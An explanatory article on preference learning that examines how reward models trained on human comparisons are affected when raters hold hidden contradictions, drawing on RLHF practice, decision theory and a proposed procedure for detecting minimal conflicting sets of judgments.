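# Preference learning when human raters fail to see what their judgments imply

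## How reward models learn from judgments, and what a hidden contradiction is

Preference learning is a family of methods for training AI systems on human judgments about which outputs are better. Developers rely on it where no answer key exists, such as for the tone of a reply, the clarity of an explanation or the right degree of caution in medical advice. A rater (called an annotator or labeler in many papers) is a person whose judgments of AI outputs serve as training data. A stated judgment is what a rater says when asked, before anyone points out a conflict. Developers use many stated judgments to build a reward model, which scores any output, and then use the scores to train the AI system.

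Each of a rater's judgments can seem right even when together they are inconsistent. Often the rater would notice the conflict only after a few more steps of reasoning. Such a set of judgments is a hidden contradiction, and standard reward model training does not check for it.

### From comparison to trained system

The best-known form of preference learning is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to answer questions, since a raw model only continues text. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores each one, and developers adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

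*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used these steps to produce InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, giving between six and 36 pairwise comparisons. The reward model learned from rankings on about 33,000 prompts. OpenAI then used it to train the language model on another 31,000 prompts without human labels, so the reward model applied what it had learned from the raters' judgments to answers that no rater had read. Raters preferred the outputs of the InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

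Developers still use this recipe. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on a series of reasoning models, describes a reward model built from a 72-billion-parameter language model and trained on human comparisons. But RLHF is now only one of several training stages. Developers also train on tasks with checkable answers, and AI models supply many of the judgments that people once gave. Lambert reports that companies still regard human data as a major technical advantage. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human judgments are noisy but have little bias, while AI judgments are less noisy but more biased.

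Some interfaces for comparing answers let raters declare a tie. The early data for Anthropic's Claude models came from an eight-point scale with no tie option, so raters had to favor one answer. Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* that almost every developer then reduces each rating to a pair, with one answer marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". The pair does not record the rater's reasons or doubts.

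### The Bradley-Terry model

To get from pairs to scores, developers usually use a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assigns every answer a score r and gives the probability that a rater prefers answer X to answer Y as

P(X preferred to Y) = 1/(1+exp(-(r(X)-r(Y))))

The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, about 73% when X is one point ahead, and about 88% when X is two points ahead. Adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a score of 3 has no meaning by itself.

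Training searches for scores that make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice. The penalty is about 0.13 if the model scores the chosen answer two points above the rejected one, and about 2.13 if it scores it two points below. Each pair therefore pushes the chosen answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down, strongly where the model had the order wrong and weakly where it had the order right by a wide margin. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes this procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. It treats the Bradley-Terry model as a local approximation to a complex feedback process, useful because it gives a simple loss.

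The approximation makes the strong assumption that one number per answer lies behind all the choices. If A scores above B and B above C, then A scores above C, whatever the raters said about A and C. A reward model fitted to circular comparisons is therefore a compromise between them. Lambert traces the justification for a single score to a 1947 theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, under which a person whose preferences satisfy certain axioms behaves as if maximizing one quantity. Lambert thinks raters satisfy essentially none of these axioms, because their preferences change during labeling, depend on framing, and can be circular when the material is complex.

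The formula also uses only comparisons, so it leaves out any general principles a rater holds and any facts the rater has confirmed about an answer. If a comparison contradicts a principle, the contradiction won't appear in the training data unless developers also record the principle.

Some now do record principles as rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a grader checks one by one. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected both rubric scores and pairwise comparisons from one pool of practicing lawyers. The lawyers judged AI-written work on 30 legal tasks, and for each task the researchers had prompted a model to produce versions at three levels of quality. The comparisons recovered the intended order with a mean rank correlation of 0.908, compared with 0.150 for the rubric scores. Rules and comparisons can thus produce different winners even when experts are judging.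 But the rubrics came from an existing benchmark, so a lawyer whose comparison went against a rubric contradicted their own beliefs only if they accepted the rubric's criteria.

### Entailment, consistency and closure

Four terms from logic make the idea of a contradiction exact.

- A set of judgments entails a further judgment if the further one must hold whenever every member of the set holds. "Every answer in this batch is in French" and "X is in this batch" entail "X is in French".
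- A set is consistent if all its members can hold together. "X is short" and "X is accurate" are consistent; "X is shorter than Y" and "Y is shorter than X" are not.
- The logical closure of a set is the set together with everything it entails. The closure of the two judgments about the French batch includes "X is in French", even if nobody ever said so.
- A minimal conflicting set is a contradictory set that becomes consistent on the removal of any one member. "It is raining", "if it is raining, the street is wet" and "the street is not wet" form such a set.

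The rain example follows a pattern from *Paradoxes*, an introduction to problems in the theory of combining judgments. In this pattern, any two of the statements "p", "if p then q" and "not q" are consistent, but all three together are contradictory.

Logical closure is an idealization when applied to people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) notes that a person who believed everything that follows logically from their beliefs would be "logically omniscient". It credits the philosopher Isaac Levi with a better reading, in which the closure contains everything a person is committed to believe, though they actually believe only part of it. A rater's stated judgments likewise commit the rater to conclusions they may never have considered.

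The closure of a contradictory set is also useless as training data. In classical logic a contradiction entails every sentence, so, as Gärdenfors (1992) observes in *Belief Revision*, the only inconsistent closed set is the whole language. If a rater's judgments contain a single contradiction, their closure includes both "X is better than Y" and "Y is better than X" for every pair of answers, even pairs unrelated to the contradiction. Anyone who wants to train on what a rater's judgments imply has to deal with the contradictions first.

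### The running example

Suppose that users ask an AI system about a medicine with a serious known side effect. A rater makes three judgments:

- The rule: an answer that states a serious known risk is better than one that leaves it out.
- The description: answer X leaves out such a risk and answer Y states it.
- The comparison, made on another day: X is better than Y.

The rule is a background rule, a general principle or fact that links one judgment to another. It covers any two answers that differ in the stated way. According to the description, X and Y differ in that way, so the rule and the description together entail that Y is better than X, but the comparison ranks X above Y. The conflict also requires the premise that two answers cannot each be better than the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) lists this asymmetry among the properties that most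 writers take to be part of the meaning of preference, so the premise is hard to reject.

The three judgments form a minimal conflicting set because dropping any one of them restores consistency. Without the rule, the rater prefers X even though it omits a risk, perhaps because X is much clearer. Without the description, the rater can hold both the rule and the comparison, since X may mention the side effect in its last line. Without the comparison, the rater accepts that Y is better.

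Logic alone gives no reason to prefer one of these ways to resolve the contradiction. Gärdenfors illustrates this with a database that contains four items: all European swans are white, the bird in the trap is a swan, the bird comes from Sweden, and Sweden is part of Europe. The bird turns out to be black, so at least one item must be removed. Which one depends on considerations outside logic, such as how much information each removal would lose or how firmly each item is established. Giving up the general statement about swans raises a further choice, because a weaker version could replace it, such as that all European swans except this one are white, or that all are white except some of the Swedish ones. The rater who gives up the rule about risks faces the same choice. The rule might hold for every pair but this one, or it might fail whenever the answer without the warning is far easier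 to understand.

Withdrawing the comparison removes or reverses one training pair, while withdrawing the rule affects how the developers should treat every other pair it applies to. If nobody notices the conflict, the reward model receives only the comparison, with X chosen and Y rejected. Enough such comparisons would teach it to favor clear, friendly answers that omit risks, even though every rater would endorse the rule if asked. Raters can miss the conflict because they make the judgments at different times and attend to different features of the answers.

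*AD4EDU* (2026), a benchmark of spoken descriptions of university lectures for blind and low-vision learners, provides a real example of raters' comparisons diverging from a written rule. Its standard penalizes long descriptions, but where two descriptions differed in length and the raters expressed a preference, they agreed with the standard on only 16.5% of 97 labels. On deixis, the use of pointing words such as "this" and "here", they agreed with it on 89.1% of 129 labels. Only four raters took part, so these figures are weak evidence about learners in general. A rater who usually prefers longer descriptions has a hidden contradiction if they also accept the standard's rule on length and have not noticed the clash. If only the designers accept that rule, the conflict is between them and the rater.

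### Other kinds of inconsistency

Several other problems in preference data look like hidden contradictions but need different treatment. The most common is random error. A tired rater clicks the wrong button, or has no opinion and picks something anyway, then answers differently when asked again. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, measured how often this happens in two public datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. They took pairs of very similar items rated by the same person and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. About 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms were inconsistent. One rater scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

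Among 44 PRISM cases with identical text, the researchers classified 25 as non-attitudes, meaning responses with no opinion behind them. They attributed another 14 to preferences that the rater had constructed on the spot from whatever consideration came to mind. Asking again is a reasonable test for both kinds of instability but a poor one for a hidden contradiction, because the rater in the running example may sincerely repeat all three judgments every time.

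Hidden contradictions are sometimes hard to distinguish from unstable ratings. In PluriHarms, one rater gave a harmfulness score of 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same help. Ghafouri and colleagues attributed the difference to surface wording. It also fits the definition of a hidden contradiction if the rater accepts that equivalent requests are equally harmful but failed to see that these two were equivalent. Instability also does not always average out as random error would. In the same dataset, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than the more consistent half.

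A hidden contradiction lies within one rater's judgments, and adding more raters does not remove it. This differs from disagreement between raters, since two people can prefer different answers while each is consistent. Ouyang and colleagues found that their raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the example of a detailed answer that one user likes and another finds too long. It calls this preference ambiguity to distinguish it from labeling mistakes.

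A rater may also lack a fact. Someone who never noticed that X leaves out the side effect holds only the rule and the comparison, which are consistent with each other. The comparison may still be a mistake, but the rater needs more information to correct it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists the preference for a fluent wrong answer among the common errors in preference data, and recommends fact-checking and expert raters to counter it. The raters in *AD4EDU* had a similar gap because they heard each description in isolation. A longer description never made them miss any of the lecture, so they did not experience the drawback that a length limit guards against. In a hidden contradiction, the rater has already supplied every premise but has not put them together. A rater who confirmed the description last week and has since forgotten it falls somewhere in between.

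Finally, some people see a conflict in their preferences and accept it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences describes three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. A buyer prefers box 1 to box 2 for its red ball, box 2 to box 3 for its green ball, and box 3 to box 1 for its blue ball, and in each comparison finds the other two colors equally attractive. The buyer can see that these preferences form a circle and still hold all three.

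The circle is a contradiction only if we assume transitivity, the rule that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Economists often treat transitivity as a requirement of rationality. In the best-known argument for it, a stamp collector with circular preferences pays ten cents for each swap to a preferred stamp, so a dealer can lead the collector round the circle forever. The argument depends on the collector always being willing to pay something for the next swap, however much they have already spent, and critics can reject that assumption. A rater who knows about a conflict and rejects the background rule behind it has made no mistake that further reasoning would reveal.

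### Four responses

A developer who finds a hidden contradiction can respond in four ways. The first is to keep the judgments as stated, which in the running example means training on the pair with X chosen. The second is repair, which means changing or dropping judgments by calculation until the rest are consistent, for example by discarding whichever of the three seems least certain. The third is to try to predict the rater's reflective closure, the judgments the rater would hold after thinking through what the stated ones imply, and train on the prediction. The fourth is exposure, which means showing the rater the conflict and letting the rater decide what to change, if anything.

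The appropriate response depends partly on why the raters' judgments count. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three possible reasons. Raters may extend the designers' own views to cases the designers have no time to judge. They may provide evidence about facts or about what a community believes. Or they may have some authority of their own over how a system should behave, as members of a representative group to which the designers have handed part of the decision.

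If the raters only extend the designers' views, the designers may overrule them at will, and repairing the running example in favor of the rule wrongs nobody. If the judgments are evidence, the contradiction means that at least one of the three is wrong, and the designers should ask which is most likely to be. Repair is hardest when the judgments have authority. A designer who then deletes the comparison because it does not fit the rule is making a decision that belonged to the raters, and logic does not justify choosing the rule over the comparison.

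## How raters come to miss an implication

A developer choosing among these responses also needs to know how the contradiction arose. The rater in the running example accepts the rule about serious risks, has confirmed that X leaves one out, and still prefers X. That preference is poor evidence of what the rater values if it comes from a lapse in reasoning, but good evidence if the rater cares more about clarity than the rule allows. Theories of bounded rationality, which describe how people with limited time, memory and computing power make decisions, explain how such a lapse can happen.

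### Logical omniscience

Standard decision theory cannot represent such a lapse because it assumes that people are logically omniscient, meaning that they believe everything their beliefs entail. No one with limited time can do this, because even a few axioms have infinitely many consequences. Lipman (1999) points out in *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience* that a real person can know the axioms of set theory and the rules of inference without knowing all the theorems.

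People can be unable to work out even a single consequence of what they are told. Lipman imagines offering someone a choice between $100 and a box that contains nothing if the 10,000th digit of the square root of 2 is 1, and $200 otherwise. If the digit is not 1, the description entails that the box holds $200, so a logically omniscient person takes the box. Someone who cannot compute the digit might reasonably take the $100.

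Decision theory usually represents uncertainty as a list of states, each a complete and consistent description of how the world might be. But mathematics fixes the digit, so no consistent state has an empty box. The theory therefore treats the box as certain to hold $200 and cannot represent the person's doubt. Leonard Savage, whose axioms underlie much of the field, acknowledged the problem in 1967 and suspected that any attempt to remove it would lead to paradox.

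Lipman solves this by adding states that are logically impossible but that the person treats as possible, which philosophers call "impossible possible worlds". Lipman derives them from the person's choices. If someone prefers the $100, the model must include a world in which the box is empty. More generally, a person recognizes that two equivalent pieces of information are equivalent if the person has the same preferences after receiving either one. Lipman adds impossible worlds so that the equivalences that hold across the enlarged list of worlds are exactly those the person recognizes.

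In a 1982 experiment by McNeil and colleagues, people failed to recognize that two descriptions of medical results were equivalent. The descriptions gave the results of surgery and radiation for lung cancer either as how many patients in 100 were alive at each stage or as how many had died. Radiation was preferred by 18% of people who read the survival figures and 44% of those who read the mortality figures. Blume, Easley and Halpern (2018), in *Constructive Decision Theory*, represent this by treating "90 of 100 live" and "10 of 100 die" as separate statements, which a person need not connect. A more sophisticated person also holds an axiom that links them. This axiom has the same role as a background rule in preference data, because without it the two statements do not conflict with anything.

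Lipman's model can describe the rater in the running example, who acts as if there were a world in which the rule and the description are true but Y is not better than X. But it excludes some other plausible raters. One is a rater with a fixed amount of time for reasoning, who might get from one piece of information to a second, or from the second to a third if they started there, but not have time to get from the first to the third. Raters who work quickly through a queue of comparisons could well be like this. The model also excludes a rater who keeps the same preference when reminded of either the rule or the description alone, but reverses it when reminded of both. Lipman concedes that situations of this kind are quite plausible.

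### Two reasonable choices that combine badly

People also miss implications they could work out with simple arithmetic. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked 150 students to imagine facing two decisions at once and to look at both before answering.

- Decision 1: A, a sure gain of $240, or B, a 25% chance of gaining $1,000 and a 75% chance of gaining nothing.
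- Decision 2: C, a sure loss of $750, or D, a 75% chance of losing $1,000 and a 25% chance of losing nothing.

In the first decision 84% chose A, and in the second 87% chose D. Each choice is defensible. A gives up only $10 of expected value for certainty, and D has the same expected value as C with a chance of losing nothing. But the student receives the sum of the two results. Adding A's $240 to each outcome of D gives a 25% chance of gaining $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Subtracting C's $750 loss from each outcome of B gives a 25% chance of gaining $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. B and C together therefore have the same odds as A and D, with $10 more in either case. When Tversky and Kahneman presented the two combinations to 86 respondents as a single choice, all of them chose the better one.

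| Combination | 25% chance | 75% chance | Share choosing it in two decisions | Share choosing it in one combined decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and D | gain $240 | lose $760 | 73% | 0% |
| B and C | gain $250 | lose $750 | 3% | 100% |

These figures compare groups and do not follow individuals. But since nobody picked A and D in the combined form, most of the students who chose that pair would presumably have rejected it if they had done the addition. Tversky and Kahneman note that the addition was fairly simple and that the instructions encouraged it.

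Economists call this pattern narrow bracketing. A narrow bracketer applies their preferences to each decision separately, while a broad bracketer applies them to the combined outcome. In *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, Rabin and Weizsäcker repeated the experiment with real money at one hundredth of the stakes, in pounds, and 28% of participants chose A and D, compared with about 60% when the sums were large and hypothetical. When they offered the four combinations as explicit options, the share choosing A and D fell to zero in the laboratory and 6% in a survey of the US population.

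The mistake does not depend on the particular numbers. Option B is option D with $1,000 added to every outcome, so the two carry the same risk at different levels of wealth. People who choose A and D give up $10 to avoid the risk at the higher level, then decline to avoid it for free at the lower level. Doing the reverse would leave them with the same risk and $10 more. Rabin and Weizsäcker prove that a similar trap exists for any narrow bracketer whose willingness to pay for certainty changes when the same sum is added to all outcomes, a group that includes almost everyone. *Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk* (2026) contains a related theorem that a person who never chooses a dominated option (one that is worse for certain than another available option) cannot bracket in any nontrivial way, whether narrowly or more broadly.

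Most people seem to bracket narrowly in experiments. Rabin and Weizsäcker estimate that 89% of decisions in their data fit the pattern, although the estimate assumes that everyone has the same attitude to risk. Ellis and Freeman (2020), in *Revealing Choice Bracketing*, avoided that assumption by giving each participant many related budgets to spend and testing each person's choices for consistency. They classified 73% of participants as narrow bracketers, 14% as broad and 5% as in between. They suggest that people may not know how to combine decisions, may not realize that doing so would benefit them, or may want to keep the task simple, but their experiments could not show which of these reasons applied.

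The desire to save effort probably doesn't fully explain why raters miss implications. *Narrow Bracketing in Work Choices* (2021) describes an experiment with online workers in which combining the decisions took almost no thought. Bracketing still changed their average willingness to work by 13–28%. Preference data often come from similar online work, and the interface usually presents the judgments separately. A rater who endorses a rule on one screen and compares X with Y on another has little reason to ask what the two judgments imply together.

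### Subjective implication

To find out which implications a rater misses, a developer needs a definition of seeing an implication. *Failures of Contingent Thinking* (Piermont and Zuazo-Garin, 2026) defines this using bets. Each bet pays a fixed sum if at least one statement on a list is true, and nothing otherwise. A person perceives that p implies q if adding p to a list that contains q never makes the bet more attractive to them.

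For example, suppose a bet pays if it rains in France tomorrow. Someone who knows that Paris is in France would pay nothing extra for the bet to also pay if it rains in Paris, because it already does. Someone who would pay extra does not see the implication. The definition covers every list because p might add nothing to a bet on q alone but add something once other statements are on the list. That would show that the person does not fully treat p as a case of q.

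Piermont and Zuazo-Garin apply this to a 1983 experiment by Tversky and Kahneman. Participants read about Linda, a bright and outspoken woman who studied philosophy and cared about social justice, and then ranked three statements by likelihood. About 85% ranked "Linda is active in the feminist movement" first, "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" second, and "Linda is a bank teller" last. But Linda cannot be a feminist bank teller without being a bank teller, so the second statement cannot be more likely than the third. People with this ranking would presumably pay to add "bank teller and feminist" to a bet on "bank teller". By the definition, they do not perceive that "bank teller and feminist" implies "bank teller".

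Bets can also help to separate explanations of the error. Some participants may have read "bank teller" as "bank teller and not a feminist", in the way that "Ani and John are my friends; John is from Australia" suggests that Ani is not. Others may have taken "and" to mean "either", as in "friends and colleagues came to the party". An experimenter can distinguish these readings, which the likelihood ranking alone cannot do, by starting with a bet on "bank teller and feminist" and offering to add "bank teller". The addition is worthless on the "either" reading, because any bank teller already wins the bet, but valuable on the "not a feminist" reading, because it covers a new case. Neither reading requires bad logic, and a rater might likewise seem to contradict a rule only because they understood its wording differently from the designers.

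A missed implication can lead a rater to make a dominated choice. Suppose offer F pays $4 if Linda is a bank teller and $2 if she is not. Offer G pays $3 if either "bank teller" or "bank teller and feminist" is true, and $1 if Linda is not a bank teller. F always pays a dollar more, so G is dominated. But a person who reads "bank teller" as excluding feminists imagines a case in which "bank teller and feminist" is true and "bank teller" is false. In that case, G's $3 and $1 payments both apply while F pays $2, so the person cannot rule out that G is better.

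Lipman's model concerns whether people recognize that two pieces of information are equivalent. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin also cover implications that run in only one direction. This suits rules about answers, because "X leaves out a serious known risk" implies "X breaks the rule" but not the reverse. They prove that if a person's preferences among bets meet very weak conditions, some set of imagined situations reproduces every implication the person perceives.

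One difficulty in applying the method to raters is that someone has to settle the bets. The medicine's leaflet can settle a bet on whether X leaves out a known side effect, but no outside fact can settle a bet on whether Y is better than X. A developer could let an expert panel decide, but the rater would then be betting on what the panel thinks. Bets are therefore better for testing how raters connect facts with other facts than how they connect facts with values.

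### Learning a fact and realizing an implication

A person's judgments can change because they learn something about the world or because they realize what their existing knowledge implies. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin show that these changes have different structures. Learning a fact removes possibilities. Someone who hears that it is freezing outside stops considering the possibility that it is warm, and can conclude that any precipitation will be snow.

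People can realize an implication without ruling out any of the situations they had imagined. In the Linda problem, a person with the first misreading imagines three situations: one where only "bank teller" is true, one where only "feminist" is true, and one where only "bank teller and feminist" is true. When they see their mistake, they keep all three situations but count "bank teller" and "feminist" as also true in the third. Their bets change even though nobody has told them anything new about Linda.

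A voting experiment by Esponda and Vespa (2014) shows how hard the second kind of change can be. In Piermont and Zuazo-Garin's adaptation, a hidden state is red or blue with equal probability, and a participant sees a signal that is right two times in three. The participant and two computers then vote, and the participant wins money if the majority matches the state. If the state is red, both computers vote red. If it is blue, each computer votes blue with probability 2/3 and red otherwise.

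The participant should vote blue whatever the signal. Their vote matters only when the computers disagree, and the computers can disagree only when the state is blue. About 80% of participants had not adopted this strategy even after 40 rounds, although it follows from rules they knew. Participants did better when they saw the computers' votes before casting their own. A split vote rules out the red state, so they no longer have to work out what would follow if the computers disagreed. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin suspect that seeing a split also makes people realize that their own vote will decide the result. They propose to test this with bets before and after people see the split.

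The distinction matters when a developer wants to correct a rater's judgment. The rater in the running example needs to realize an implication, and the voting experiment suggests that a concrete fact can sometimes prompt this. If the interface displayed "X does not mention the side effect" beside the comparison, it would remind the rater of the description when the rule applies. If the rater then changed their preference, the developer would not know whether the rater had forgotten the description or had failed to apply the rule to it.

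### How a reward learner could use this

A reward model normally treats a label as a noisy report of the rater's values. The account so far implies that the label also depends on which implications the rater saw. *Hypothetical Expected Utility* (Piermont, 2021) separates these influences by modeling a choice as the result of what the person wants, how likely they think each possibility is, and how they interpret the information they receive.

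Piermont illustrates the model with the Monty Hall problem. A prize is behind one of three doors, and a contestant picks door 1. The host knows where the prize is and always opens one of the other doors to reveal a goat. In this case the host opens door 2, and the contestant may switch to door 3. Before the host acts, the chance that the prize is behind door 1 and the host will open door 2 is 1/6. The chance that the prize is behind door 3 and the host will open door 2 is 1/3. Once door 2 is open, the prize is therefore twice as likely to be behind door 3 as behind door 1.

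Many people see no reason to switch. In Piermont's model, they interpret "the host opened door 2" as only "the prize is not behind door 2". They therefore still count the case in which the prize is behind door 1 and the host opens door 3, which also has a 1/6 chance, so the two closed doors seem equally likely to hide the prize. A contestant who stays keeps a one-third chance of winning the prize instead of taking a two-thirds chance. An observer who assumed perfect reasoning would have to conclude that the contestant wanted the goat, but one who allowed for the misinterpretation could conclude that the contestant wanted the prize.

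Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose a similar correction for human feedback. They describe an AI system's behavior by a set of features, such as correctness or politeness. They define a behavior's true value by multiplying the strength of each feature by how much the rater cares about it, then adding the results. The rater's feedback follows the same formula, but with the strength the rater *believes* each feature has. The believed and actual strengths can differ because the rater did not see everything, or saw everything but could not judge a feature, such as the correctness of a long proof.

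In the running example, suppose the rater values each point of clarity at 1 and an omitted serious risk at −5. X has three points of clarity and omits a risk; Y has one point and omits nothing. X is worth 3 − 5 = −2 and Y is worth 1. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a rater who took everything into account would choose X only about 5% of the time. If the rater does not think of the omission during the comparison, X seems to be worth 3, and the rater chooses it about 88% of the time.

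An ordinary reward model has to fit the 88% using the features X actually has. If other comparisons have already shown that clarity is worth 1 per point, the model can fit the data only by giving the omission a value of zero, as if the rater did not mind missing warnings. A model that accounted for the rater not noticing the omission would infer that the rater likes clarity and leave the value of the warning uncertain.

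### The identification problem

The correction works only if the learner knows what the rater failed to see, and the learner cannot find this out from choices alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behavior. The planner includes all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behavior p(R) and has to infer both p and R from it.

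Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function is compatible with any behavior. The proof takes one line: for any behavior, there is a planner that ignores the reward and produces that behavior. More observations do not help, since the result holds even if the observer can predict everything the person will do. Three different raters could all choose X in the running example:

- a careful rater who values clarity more than warnings;
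- a careless rater who values warnings more but overlooked the omission;
- a perverse rater who wants bad answers and systematically picks the opposite of what they want.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we cannot identify what a person wants by choosing the simplest theory that fits their behavior, as scientists often do when theories fit the data equally well. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Two very short descriptions are that the person wants exactly what they do and always gets it, and that the person wants nothing and acts by reflex. A realistic description of human desires and biases is longer than either. Reversing both the desires and the way the person acts on them also gives another description of almost the same length that fits the same behavior. This part of the argument is less rigorous than the theorem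 because program length depends on the programming language, and they have to assume a "reasonable" one.

The Bradley-Terry model avoids the problem by assuming a planner (a rule for how people turn values into choices). It treats people as noisily rational, meaning they usually choose what they value more and make random errors. Armstrong and Mindermann note that this assumption gives wrong answers when people repeat the same mistake, because the learner treats the mistake as a preference. Narrow bracketing and missed implications are mistakes of this kind.

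A developer cannot avoid this problem by asking raters about their principles, because endorsing a principle is also behavior and the theorem applies to it too. The rater in the running example may have endorsed the rule because it sounded responsible, while the comparison may show what they care about. To treat the rule as the better guide to the rater's preferences, the developer has to assume that people are more reliable about general principles than about cases. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this sort normative, because observation alone cannot establish them. They add that people must already share many such assumptions, since people often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

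### Assumptions and data that would help

It is useful to assume that a rater's values stay the same when only the presentation changes. Developers can then vary how much reasoning a judgment requires and attribute any difference to reasoning. Rabin and Weizsäcker used this method when they offered the combined gambles as explicit options. In another of their problems, however, dominated choices fell only from 50% to 29% in the combined form, and they could not explain the remainder. The assumption also fails when a rater has no opinion about X and Y, because the presentation may create the rater's answers. Researchers who show people their own inconsistencies need the same assumption if they want to interpret a revised judgment as a correction.

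In the worked example, the developer could recover the missing value by varying the presentation. Without any prompt, the rater chooses X 88% of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of 2 and means each point of clarity is worth 1. Suppose the developer highlights the omission in other, equivalent comparisons and the rate falls to 5%. The score difference is now −3, so the omission must be worth −5. Both steps assume the developer knows what the rater noticed in each condition.

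Lang and Forré give a general condition for such a recovery. Given the features the rater believes each example has, a learner can infer the rater's values up to an ambiguity: changes in the values that would leave all the feedback the same. If the rater never notices an omission, for example, every possible penalty for omissions fits the labels equally well. The ambiguity disappears if the rater's beliefs about the examples, taken together, vary in enough ways to cover the combinations of features that can occur. A developer could therefore learn more from a few comparisons in which the rater plainly sees the omission than from thousands in which they overlook it.

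No developer has a full list of the features that raters care about or of their beliefs about each example. Lang and Forré show that a less exact model of raters is enough if it can represent every set of values and every pattern of feedback that the true one allows, and leaves no ambiguity. They suggest building it from the internal representations of a large AI model, which may already contain the features that people use. The proposal is theoretical, and they report no experiment testing it. To handle hidden contradictions, the model of raters would also have to predict which implications a rater overlooked. But an AI model that correctly represents the omission in X may represent it just as strongly when the rater has missed it.

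There is direct evidence that raters' beliefs about an AI system's capabilities affect their labels. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. A rater who expects the trained system to drive perfectly prefers the cliff road, while one who expects mistakes prefers the inland road. In the paper's study with human participants, influencing what people believed about the system's abilities changed their preferences by a statistically significant amount.

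They also prove a limit on the harm from a wrong belief. If the rater misjudges the long-run value of one action in one situation by δ, compared with the belief that would lead to the best trained system, the system's expected total reward falls by at most δ/(1−γ), where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count. With γ = 0.9, the loss is at most ten times the error. The proof assumes labels without noise and a system that obeys every label, so it applies only loosely to language models. The beliefs are also forecasts of what the system will do, and a rater can forecast perfectly and still miss what their own rule implies.

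The experiment still shows how to obtain some of the missing data. Researchers can estimate how much labels depend on a belief by deliberately changing the belief and observing the labels, provided that the intervention doesn't also change the rater's values. A developer could study implications the same way, by reminding some raters of the rule, some of the description, some of both and some of neither before they compare X with Y. If only the raters who receive both reminders switch to Y, they had probably failed to combine the two. If nobody switches, the raters may value clarity more than the rule allows, or the reminders may have been too weak for them to see the connection.

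## Finding contradictions in preference data

A developer can run such an experiment only on conflicts that someone has already found. A computer can do much of the searching if the developer has recorded each rater's rules and factual judgments along with the comparisons.

### The detection procedure

Detection takes five steps:

1. Collect the rater's comparisons, the rules the rater accepts and the facts the rater has confirmed about particular answers.
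2. Translate each judgment into a proposition, a statement that is either true or false.
3. Add background rules that raters rarely state, such as the rule that two answers cannot each be better than the other.
4. Test whether all the propositions can be true together.
5. If they cannot, return one or more minimal conflicting sets.

In the running example, the rule about risks covers every pair of answers, so the computer first writes out a version for each pair. One version is "if X leaves out a serious known risk and Y states it, then Y is better than X". Together with the description and the background rule from step 3, this version contradicts the comparison.

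A real file would contain many other judgments. If this one also includes "X is polite" and "Z is better than X", the test shows that the five judgments cannot all hold, but not which of them conflict. A simple way to find out is to remove them one at a time, putting a judgment back only if the rest are consistent without it. The rest still conflict after "X is polite" is removed, and then after "Z is better than X" is removed too, so both stay out. Removing the rule, the description or the comparison leaves the rest consistent, so each of these goes back in. Those three form the minimal conflicting set.

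This method needs one test per judgment and finds one conflicting set. If there are several, the order in which the computer removes judgments determines which one it finds. The developer has to decide which propositions the computer may remove. A rule entered as fixed can never appear in a conflicting set, so any rule that a rater might reject should be removable, as the judgments are.

### What detection costs

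The fourth step is an instance of the satisfiability problem, which Stephen Cook proved to be NP-complete in 1971. No known method solves every case in time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size, but specialized programs solve many large practical cases quickly.

The running example is easy to check because each rule draws one definite conclusion from definite conditions. The computer can start from the known facts and apply the rules until it reaches a contradiction or can derive nothing new. Rules with alternative conclusions are harder to check. For example, "If X is better than Y, then X is clearer or more accurate" leaves two possibilities, and 30 such rules give about a billion combinations.

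Listing all the conflicts can take much longer than finding one. Suppose a rater looks at 20 answers separately and places each in the better half of the batch. At most ten can belong there, so any 11 of these judgments form a minimal conflicting set. There are 167,960 ways to choose 11 judgments from 20, so a developer would normally stop after finding a few of these sets.

Collecting the information may cost more than the computing, because the developer has to pay raters to confirm facts about the answers and say which rules they accept.

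### Why cycles are the easy case

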